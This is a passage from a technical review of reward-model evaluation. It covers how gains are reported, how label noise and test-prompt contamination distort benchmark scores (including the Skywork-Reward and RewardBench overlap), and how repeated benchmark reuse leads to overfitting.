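| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

A model that ranked every pair at random would have no drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the altered ones, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a better model. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the altered pairs and fell by 4.2 on the originals, so more than half of the reduction in the drop came from doing worse on the originals. In Safety, the drop shrank by over a third even though the new model was less accurate on both kinds of pair.

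Wu and colleagues report the drop in accuracy because they want to measure robustness, meaning that rewording should not change the ranking. They also report accuracy on the altered pairs as a measure of quality, because a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless. They trust it more than accuracy on the originals, which overfitting may have inflated. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised the benchmark could score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pairs.

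That argument is strong for leading models whose developers watched the RewardBench leaderboard, but weaker here because both models in the comparison were trained on HelpSteer2, a separate dataset of rated conversations. The 4.2-point drop on the originals may well reflect a real loss of ability.

On Wu and colleagues' preferred measure of quality, the Chat Hard gain is 3.6 percentage points, which is also a 7% relative increase in accuracy, an 8% reduction in errors, or an 88% increase in accuracy above chance. Its margin of error depends on how strongly the results for different versions of the same prompt are correlated. Nineteen kinds of alteration turn Chat Hard's 456 prompts into up to 8,664 altered pairs. If the two models disagree on 16% of those pairs, the margin is 0.8 points when results for versions of the same prompt are uncorrelated and 3.7 points when they are perfectly correlated.

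The better evidence for the method comes from using its reward models. A language model judge preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of cases when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers or supplied such picks as training data. Among answers of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Those samples had only 100 to 250 prompts each, so the margin of error is 6 to 10 points.

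### Published gains restated in points

Several papers report a relative gain with only a "%" sign. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reward model, which judges answers about images, beats the previous best on MM-RLHF-RewardBench "by 11.9% in accuracy". The two accuracies are 82.0% and 91.8%, so the gain is 9.8 points. The paper's table also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 82.4%, which would make the lead 9.4 points. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the paper reports a gain of 14.2% in one place and about 18% in another.

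The first benchmark is also much smaller, with 170 pairs to the second's 1,247, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). It also has a strict score, which counts a prompt only if the model ranks all its pairs correctly. On that score, BaseReward's relative gain is 23.32%, from 65.2% to 80.4%. These scores fit 30 and 37 correct prompts out of 46, a difference of seven. By the exact sign test, that difference is significant only if BaseReward failed on at most one prompt that the older model got right. Zhang and colleagues also chose the design of BaseReward's scoring layer by comparing results on this benchmark, so some of the gain may come from selection.

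*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier model from an overlapping team, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It describes the model's VL-RewardBench score of 71.9% as an improvement of 8.4% in the abstract and 9.3% in the text. As relative gains, these figures fit baselines of 66.3% and 65.8% respectively. The BaseReward table lists another earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 67.2%, which makes R1-Reward's lead 4.7 points.

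*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) labels its headline figure as relative. Its reward model improves on its untrained base models by an average of 8.7%, or 6.6 percentage points, over two benchmarks and two model sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, "5.33%" is the difference between win rates of 14.66% and 19.99%, so it means points, and the relative gain would be 36%. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On the first RewardBench, scalar reward models trained on the same data beat PaTaRM's by 2.0 and 2.7 points, as the paper reports, but on the other benchmark PaTaRM's lead by 8.4 and 9.4.

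In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), gains written with a percent sign are always in percentage points. For example, the paper reports an increase from 70.58% to 73.06% on conversations from the OpenAssistant project as a "2.48% rise". *RM-R1* (2025) reports exceeding the best baseline "by up to 8.7%" without specifying whether that means percentage points or a relative percentage. With a baseline of 75%, the gain would be 8.7 points under the first reading and 6.5 points under the second.

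| Model and test | Printed gain | Gain in points | 95% interval | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward, MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 11.9% | 9.8 | 2.7 to 16.9 | 170 |
| BaseReward, strict score | 23.32% | 15.2 | −2.7 to 33.1 | 46 |
| BaseReward, VL-RewardBench | 14.2% | 10.2 | 7.0 to 13.5 | 1,247 |
| R1-Reward, VL-RewardBench | 8.4% | 5.6 | 2.0 to 9.2 | 1,247 |
| PaTaRM 8B, first RewardBench | 7.9% | 6.2 | 3.9 to 8.5 | 2,985 |
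| Method of Qin and colleagues, OpenAssistant | 2.48% | 2.5 | −1.6 to 6.5 | 952 |

These intervals are unpaired, so they are probably too wide. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses unpaired errors, because the benchmark papers do not provide results for each test item. A wide interval for one gain can also make a paper's evidence look weaker than it is. Qin and colleagues tried their method on five models and six datasets, and accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than the OpenAssistant result alone.

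The term "percentage points" makes clear that a gain is absolute rather than relative. Kaufmann and colleagues write that their method leads by "3.0 percentage points" on RewardBench 2. In relative terms, the same lead would be 5.7%.

### How wrong labels shrink a gain

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the test pairs have their chosen and rejected answers swapped, at random. A model with true accuracy $p$ gets credit when it is right on a correctly labelled pair or wrong on a swapped one:

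$$m = p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

A perfect model scores $1-\varepsilon$, which is the ceiling. An increase in true accuracy raises the measured accuracy $m$ by only $1-2\varepsilon$ times as much.

Wrong labels also raise the number of pairs a comparison needs, by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. They shrink the accuracy difference to be detected but don't change the share of pairs on which the two models disagree, because a swapped label only moves the credit from one model to the other.

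| Wrong labels | Ceiling | Measured gain when the true gain is 6 points | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5.4 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 4.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 70% | 2.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 60% | 1.2 | 25 times |

At 8% discordance, the 6,300 pairs needed to detect a true 1-point gain become about 9,800 if a tenth of the labels are wrong.

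Randomly swapped labels affect the four measures differently. They make the error reduction look too small, because the old model's apparent mistakes include pairs that it ranked correctly. The relative gain above chance stays the same, because both models' leads over 50% shrink by the same factor, but it has a wide confidence interval.

### Whether older preference sets really stop at 60 to 70%

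Lambert and colleagues treat 60 to 70% accuracy as a ceiling on older human preference sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summarisation data. If random label errors caused such a ceiling, 30 to 40% of the labels would have to be wrong. A true 6-point gain would then be measured as 2.4 points at a 30% error rate and 1.2 points at 40%.

Later results exceed 70%, so the 60 to 70% range is better read as the level where earlier models stalled than as a ceiling. Qin and colleagues report a seven-billion-parameter reward model with 72.0% accuracy on the Anthropic data and 73.9% on the summarisation data.

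Part of the confusion may come from treating the agreement between two annotators as the ceiling. If each errs independently at rate $\varepsilon$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement}=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

An agreement of 72.6%, which Qin and colleagues cite for OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives an error rate of 16% and a ceiling of 84%. Agreement of 60 to 70% gives ceilings of 72 to 82%. A perfect model can outscore a second annotator because only one side of the comparison then contains errors. (Where people simply have different tastes, $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that go against the majority, and the ceiling is the score of a model that always predicts the majority's choice.)

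### Measuring gains against the ceiling

If no model can exceed 70%, a rise from 60% to 66% closes 60% of the remaining gap, and calling it 6 points seems to undersell it. The algebra supports this. With $a$ and $b$ as the true accuracies and $m_a$ and $m_b$ as the measured ones,

$$\frac{m_b-m_a}{(1-\varepsilon)-m_a}=\frac{b-a}{1-a}$$

Dividing by the distance to the ceiling recovers the true error reduction. In the example, the true accuracies would be 75% and 90%.

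The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. The same rise closes 86% of the gap if the ceiling is 67%, 40% if it is 75% and 30% if it is 80%. Estimates are seldom precise enough to choose among these ceilings, and they vary with the method used.

- *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, had three annotators with doctoral training rank the reports. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their rankings. The later figure no longer comes from independent judgements.
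- *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) replaced the language model that had labelled its answers with three others. Of the 156 test pairs, 148 kept their direction. Across the whole dataset 91.7% did, but only 1.2% reversed. Counting every change as an error gives a ceiling of 92%, and counting only reversals gives 99%.
- Ma and colleagues gave a language model the criteria behind the labels in their test of personal preferences, and it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. The best reward model reached 75.9%. That rules out noisy labels as the main reason for the gap, though a model without the criteria may be unable to infer them all from a user's history.
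- *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports about 90% on its own benchmark when people, rather than the model, write the critiques that its reward model scores. BaseReward later reached 91.8%. On 170 pairs the two are indistinguishable, but a score of this kind is a reference point and not a maximum.

Label errors are also unlikely to be random. They probably cluster on pairs where the answers are close in quality, and annotators can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A reward model that learns this bias gains measured accuracy while its true accuracy falls, and no correction based on $\varepsilon$ will reveal the drop.

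When comparing two models, only label errors on the discordant pairs matter, because a wrong label on any other pair changes both scores equally. If a share $\varepsilon_d$ of the discordant pairs have wrong labels, the expected measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon_d$. Discordant pairs are often close calls, so $\varepsilon_d$ may be well above the average error rate. With 8% discordance, the first RewardBench would have about 240 such pairs, few enough for several annotators to recheck without seeing which model preferred which answer. The corrected counts would give the gain in percentage points, with no need to estimate a ceiling.

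## Test prompts in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, answers or labels in a model's training data. It can make a gain look larger than it is, because the model may rank some test pairs correctly only by having been trained on them. Wrong labels in a test set usually make a gain look smaller. The best-documented case of contamination for reward models is a 2024 training set that shared prompts with almost a quarter of RewardBench. But scores went up when the training set's developers removed most of the shared material and retrained.

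### What can leak

If only the prompt of a test pair leaks, the reward model has been trained on that prompt with other answers. It may have learned what a good answer to the prompt looks like, but it cannot have memorised which of the two test answers was preferred. If the answers also leak but the label does not, the model has been trained on both answers without either being marked as better. If the prompt, answers and label all leak, the model can memorise the ranking, so its accuracy on those pairs does not show how accurate it will be on new ones.

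It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found benchmark questions that overlap heavily with a language model's training text, but notes that the overlapping text may not reveal the answer. The effect of leaked questions is also uncertain for JudgeBench, whose pairs come from public exam and coding questions. Its developers argue that leaks matter little because the judge compares two answers newly written by GPT-4o. But a judge that has memorized that the correct option is C can pick the answer ending in C without assessing the reasoning. *RTLC* (2026), which tests a prompting method on JudgeBench, does not resolve the issue and recommends repeating the test on fresh items every few months.

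Leaked answers can greatly raise a language model's benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%.

Contamination, where test items appear in the training data, differs from tuning to a benchmark's scores and from training on data in the benchmark's style. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls the latter biased overtraining, because the model has practised the task but not the particular test items.

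*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) tested five Skywork reward models on 154 JudgeBench knowledge questions. The prompts tell the answering model to repeat its final letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect the correct answer. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while the other four models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The 40M model clearly relied on the format, although the difference between its loss and theirs is only about 12 questions. It could have learned the format from JudgeBench itself or from other data that uses it, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

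### How test material gets into training data

Test prompts can enter training data most simply when developers reuse public prompts. RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, and Lambert and colleagues warned that some developers might have trained on two of them, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. According to Lambert's textbook, two popular training sets also overlap with tests. Evol-CodeAlpaca overlaps with HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and NuminaMath overlaps with MATH, a set of competition problems. RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs draw on both tests, so a developer can train on RewardBench prompts without using RewardBench itself.

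Test prompts can also enter the training data less obviously, through synthetic data. In the Magpie method, researchers give a language model an empty chat template, and the model fills in a user's question and then answers it. If the model memorised benchmark prompts during its own training, it may reproduce them as supposedly new questions.

A third route involves a judge's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the language model that judges answers is related to the one that generated the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student model on each set of answers, and had all three original models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's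 rate for the same student, as a percentage of the average. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the first rate is 10 points above the average of 50%, an excess of 20%.

With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends heavily on the pair of models. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a sibling of the generator and to 2.8% when it came from an older series. We can tell from these scores that judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is right. On answer pairs with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly favoured related models' answers 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate labelled set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

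For reward models, the closest equivalent is when one language model labels both the training pairs and the test pairs. When Li and colleagues had the generators supply preferences between answers instead of writing the answers, the leakage score was only 5.2%. GPT-4o, which labelled the Tulu preference data, also helped to label the Factuality and Safety domains of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that training on the Tulu data helps more with Factuality than training on the Skywork data, as preference leakage would predict, but that the Skywork data helps more with Safety.

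### How n-gram matching works

Researchers usually look for leaked prompts by searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces. Nathan Lambert, posting on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, published the script that found the Skywork overlap. It works in three steps:

1. It converts every prompt to lower case and drops punctuation and one-letter words.
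2. It slides a window of seven words along each prompt, one word at a time, and records every run. It repeats this with windows of eight to thirteen words.
3. It flags a training prompt that shares at least one run with a benchmark prompt.

Two prompts that share thirteen consecutive words also share seven, so the longer windows change only the score that ranks the matches. One RewardBench prompt that the rule matched asks for TikTok advertising keywords and includes the words "Your task is to come up with keywords". The table shows how the rule would treat three training prompts, of which the last two are invented.

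| Training prompt | Shared run of seven words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Many | Correctly flagged |
| "Suggest search terms for adverts on TikTok" | None | Missed |
| "Your task is to come up with names for a bakery" | "your task is to come up with" | Wrongly flagged |

A larger $n$ produces fewer false alarms and more misses. *Tmax* (2026) uses 13-grams to avoid spurious matches. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared lengths from 8 to 20 on 13 benchmarks and found that anything above 8 missed contamination that affected scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reduces false alarms by also requiring a shared title, name or source. That rule removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

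No choice of $n$ catches paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test item in different words. One test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does this. The researchers then applied the filters that several laboratories use. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another.

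### The Skywork-Reward case

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained two reward models on about 82,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, which put it first by 1.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5.

The RewardBench team then found that 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt. Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, but could not trace each one. Some of the benchmark's prompts originally came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

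| Section | Pairs | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| All | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

Liu and colleagues removed the 4,957 matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the rest as version 0.2. This cut the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of matching benchmark prompts fell only from 673 to 460. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes scores from version 0.2 as decontaminated, which is too generous because 15% of the benchmark prompts still match. Other datasets have the same problem. Preference 700K, a larger mixture that many developers use, matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

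After retraining on version 0.2, both averages rose.

| Section | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The paper states that scores rose in every category except Chat, but this is true only of the smaller model. The larger one improved in Chat and lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard.

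### Why the scores may have risen

The argument that overlap inflated the original scores has three premises: the training set contained benchmark prompts, training on a prompt makes a reward model more accurate on test pairs with that prompt, and the test set had enough such pairs to affect the average. If all three are true, removing the overlap should lower the scores.

The first premise is true for at least some of the matches, since Lambert's examples include prompts with long identical openings. The third is plausible, because matched prompts carry about 17% of the weight in the average. The retraining result therefore counts mainly against the second premise. The prompts leaked, but the Magpie pairs had newly generated answers and labels from the reward model ArmoRM. The Preference 700K results are also evidence against the second premise, since models trained on that dataset scored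 only 86.9 and 88.1 despite its larger overlap, though the datasets differ in many other respects.

The rise itself is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce it. Each score comes from a single training run. When the Skywork team later trained three reward models on interchangeable subsets of data, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report, average scores differed by up to 0.6 points, about as much as the rises here. On RewardBench 2 the order even reverses. The original models score 75.8 and 73.1 there, and the cleaned ones 75.3 and 71.7. The 2.0-point rise in Reasoning for the larger model is harder to attribute to chance, but most of the overlap was in that section, so contamination would have predicted a fall. (Scores on its mathematics pairs also depend partly on how the answers are formatted.)

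Liu and colleagues suggest instead that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. ArmoRM's results give this little support. ArmoRM is about 20 points less accurate in Chat Hard than in Reasoning, so if they are right, its labels should have done the most harm in Chat Hard. After cleaning, however, one model gained 1.1 points there and the other lost 1.5. Comparing the removed answers with the benchmark's would test the idea directly, but they left that for future work.

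The team also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, whereas their description of the original training mentions only two full epochs. Some of the rise may therefore come from a better stopping point rather than the change in data.

Finally, the cleaned models may have kept an advantage on the 460 prompts that still matched. Cleaning eliminated matches for only 213 prompts, or 7% of the benchmark. Even if contamination had raised accuracy on those by 10 points, removing it would have lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The team also retrained after removing every matching pair and described the results as virtually identical. This makes the remaining overlap a less likely explanation, but they give no figures and mention some tuning of the settings.

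Chance alone can explain the higher averages. The case is some evidence that leaked prompts with new answers add little to a reward model's score, but it doesn't test the effect of leaked answers or labels. It also doesn't account for what the base models had already learned. If Llama 3.1 8B had already memorised RewardBench prompts, both versions of the smaller reward model would have inherited that knowledge.

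### Estimating and bounding the inflation

A more direct test compares accuracy on matched and unmatched items. Let $s$ be the share of items that match, $a_m$ the accuracy on those and $a_u$ the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is $a = s\,a_m+(1-s)\,a_u$, and subtracting $a_u$ from both sides gives

$$a-a_u = s\,(a_m-a_u)$$

The inflation equals the matched share times the lift in accuracy on matched items, provided that matched and unmatched items would otherwise have had equal accuracy. Singh and colleagues call this inflation the estimated performance gain. For the largest model in Meta's first Llama series, they estimate it at 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. But a large matched share doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions, a trivia test, matched Llama 3's training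 data, with virtually no effect on the score.

These estimates can be too high because both studies chose the matching threshold using the estimated gains themselves. The same selection effect raises the score of the best of many training runs.

The formula also gives an upper limit when results for individual items are missing. The most that contamination could have done is make every matched answer correct. The accuracy on unmatched items would then be $(a-s)/(1-s)$, so

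$$\text{inflation} \le \frac{s\,(1-a)}{1-s}$$

For the original 27B Skywork model, the limit is 0.5 points in Chat, 0.8 in Chat Hard, 0.8 in Safety and about 3.0 in Reasoning (assuming equal accuracy on code and mathematics). The limit for the average is therefore about 1.3 points, slightly more than the model's 1.1-point lead on the leaderboard. The overlap could have put the model in first place, but it cannot account for most of its 5.7-point lead over the same base model trained on Preference 700K. If the lift on matched items was 2 points, the average was inflated by only about 0.3.

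These limits assume that matched items are no harder than the others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs match, and an uncontaminated model would rank 60% of them correctly, against 85% of the rest. If contamination raises accuracy on the matched pairs to 85%, both groups have the same accuracy and the estimated inflation is zero, even though contamination has raised overall accuracy by 5 points.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, estimate how the model would have done on the contaminated items without the leak. Their method combines two estimates for each item, the probability that the model memorised it and the probability that a model that hadn't seen it would get it right. The corrected score relies on the observed result where memorisation is unlikely and on the second estimate where it is likely. To calibrate the first estimate,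 developers add a few test items to the training data. Ten were enough to calibrate simple memorisation detectors, but the detectors did little better than guessing on items that the model had seen only once.

Comparisons of matched and unmatched items also fail if training on some test items improves performance on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Comparing the two halves would have shown no inflation. But they trained on full worked solutions, so leaked prompts alone may have a much weaker effect.

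To help with the first problem, researchers can train a control reward model without the matching prompts and check whether the contaminated model's lead over it is larger on matched items than on unmatched ones. Any difference in difficulty then affects both models. RewardBench has 673 matched and 2,312 unmatched prompts, so if exactly one model is right on 5% of pairs in each group, the standard error is about 1.0 point. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 2.7 points on matched prompts, equivalent to an inflation of 0.6 points in plain accuracy. The Skywork checkpoints and the list of matching prompts are public, but version 0.2 is only a partial control because 460 matching prompts remain in its training data.

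### Fresh prompts, newer benchmarks and private tests

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unreleased prompts, partly to avoid contamination. They also found no overlap between the benchmark's prompts and twenty widely used language model tests. That check keeps the benchmark independent of the tests developers later run on their chat models, but it does not cover the datasets they use to train reward models.

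New benchmark prompts protect best against contamination soon after they are published. Wang suspects that contamination contributed to Skywork-Reward-V2's very high scores on seven benchmarks, since the team has not released its training data. But RewardBench 2 had been public for only about a month when those scores appeared, and the 40M model still scored highest among the models compared on it, so leaked prompts probably don't explain that result. Later scores lack this protection because anyone training a reward model can now download the full benchmark.

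Researchers can also choose benchmarks by date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no earlier than one month before its base model. This limits leaks through the base model but not through preference data collected afterwards. Release dates can also help rule out suspected leaks. Wang points out that Llama 3.1 8B beats the newer Qwen3 8B by 6.4 points on average after training on the same Skywork data, and suggests that contamination in the base model may contribute. But Llama 3.1 came out before RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so its training data cannot include their answer pairs, though it may include the questions those pairs answer.

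*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds its tests from the validation sets of existing datasets. Developers normally leave these sets out of training, but if a developer includes them, the test prompts will be in the training data.

Overlap can also pass from one model to the next. The Skywork team reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data. The team built its 2025 dataset starting from version 0.2, which has 445 matching prompts. In response to the original discovery, the RewardBench maintainers flagged models known to have used the contaminated data. Wang objects that such flags reward developers who keep their data secret, and proposes labelling every model by how much its developers disclose.

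For the longer term, Wang suggests keeping some test sets private. This stops developers from training on the items if the organisers prevent leaks during testing. It also stops outsiders from checking the labels or searching for overlap themselves.

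## Whether benchmark gains carry over to new data and to use

Benchmark overfitting occurs when gains from repeated tuning to one benchmark do not carry over to new data. It can arise whenever many teams test their ideas on the same public pairs and keep whatever raises the score, even if no prompts have leaked and everyone is honest.

### How honest teams can overfit a benchmark together

Suppose a standard recipe produces reward models that rank 90% of all pairs correctly. Fifty teams each make one change that doesn't affect this overall accuracy, such as a slightly different mix of training data, and each changed model disagrees with the original on 2% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Chance moves each team's score up or down by about 0.26 points, and the luckiest of the fifty gains about 0.6 points. That team publishes its recipe, and the others drop their ideas. Fifty teams then repeat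 the process, starting from the published recipe.

After five such rounds, the leading model scores about 92.3% on RewardBench but still ranks only 90% of new pairs correctly. The 2.3-point gain is less than five times 0.6 because each change also undoes some of the earlier luck. If all 250 teams had changed the original recipe instead, the best score would have risen by only about 0.7 points. Building on one another's selected results therefore roughly triples the inflation, and readers may not suspect it because no single paper contains a large search.

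The example assumes that a lucky change keeps its advantage on these pairs when another team retrains. That is plausible if the new data mix happens to suit these prompts, but luck that comes only from the random seed disappears with retraining.

### What the theory of test-set reuse predicts

Developers can safely score a very large number of models on one test set if they finalize all the models before seeing any results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, one model's accuracy on 2,985 pairs is within 2.5 points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. For a thousand models at once, the margin is 4.2 points, and for a million it is 5.4.

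This guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to decide what to test next. Suppose a laboratory has 1,001 reward models that score answers at random. It tests each one on the 2,985 pairs and reverses the scores of any model below 50%, so every model is now slightly above 50%, with an average of 50.7%. It then takes a majority vote of the models on each pair. The vote is right on about 68% of the test pairs but only 50% of new ones. The laboratory never trained on the labels, but the 1,001 scores gave it enough information to fit them. In the worst case, the error grows with the square root of the number of scores the laboratory has seen, rather than with the square root of that number's logarithm.

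In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test set safely by limiting what each query reveals. Their procedure compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns nothing new about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added. It allows only a limited number of these noisy answers.

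The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler rule for competitions, called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. One version sets the margin at the paired standard error of the difference. In the invented example, a typical change of 0.26 points is one paired standard error, so the rule would hide most lucky changes from the developer.

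Both methods require hidden labels. The labels for RewardBench and its successor are public, so developers can score as many variants as they like on their own computers. Applying the Ladder to leaderboard submissions would not prevent this.

### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

The theory describes what can happen in bad cases. Measuring how much overfitting happens in practice requires a new test set built in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two image recognition benchmarks that the field had tuned to for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the original sources, repeated the labelling procedures, and tested a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets.

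They split the drop in a model's score into three parts:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \underbrace{(\text{old score} - A_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{new}} - \text{new score})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ is the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of pictures like those in the old set, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the same for the new set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on the smaller CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 pictures, so sampling error accounts for at most about one point.

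To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the comparison, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the leading model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all models, each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The researchers also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder and that overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

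That conclusion depends partly on the scale. The leading ImageNet model's error rate rose by 63%, from 17.1% to 27.8%, while AlexNet's rose by only 29%. The ranking is the same on either scale, and it hardly changed except among models that were nearly tied. The top ImageNet model dropped to third, and the fourth-placed model, which had been 0.4 points behind it, moved into first.

ImageNet's original set, with 50,000 pictures, is also much larger than reward model benchmarks. Chance gains shrink with the square root of the number of test items, so each lucky change in the invented example would have raised the score only a quarter as much on a set that size. ImageNet's rankings stayed mostly intact after years of reuse, but a benchmark with 2,985 pairs has less protection against chance gains that build up through reuse.

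### RewardBench leaders on newer benchmarks

For reward models, the available comparisons use different benchmarks rather than rebuilt copies of the old one. When Liu and colleagues introduced Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025, they plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models against their averages on seven newer benchmarks. The overall correlation was positive, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the averages on the newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same.

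Their main results table gives scores on six newer benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The last column below averages the six.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.4 |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
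| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 76.9 |

The table partly contradicts the pessimistic reading. Its first five rows are among the eight open reward models that come from other teams or from Skywork's first series. Across those eight, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.90 with the six-benchmark averages, and one more point on RewardBench goes with about one more point on the average. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.54 to 0.98. The four models with the highest RewardBench scores are also the four largest, so the correlation may mostly reflect larger models doing better on all the benchmarks.

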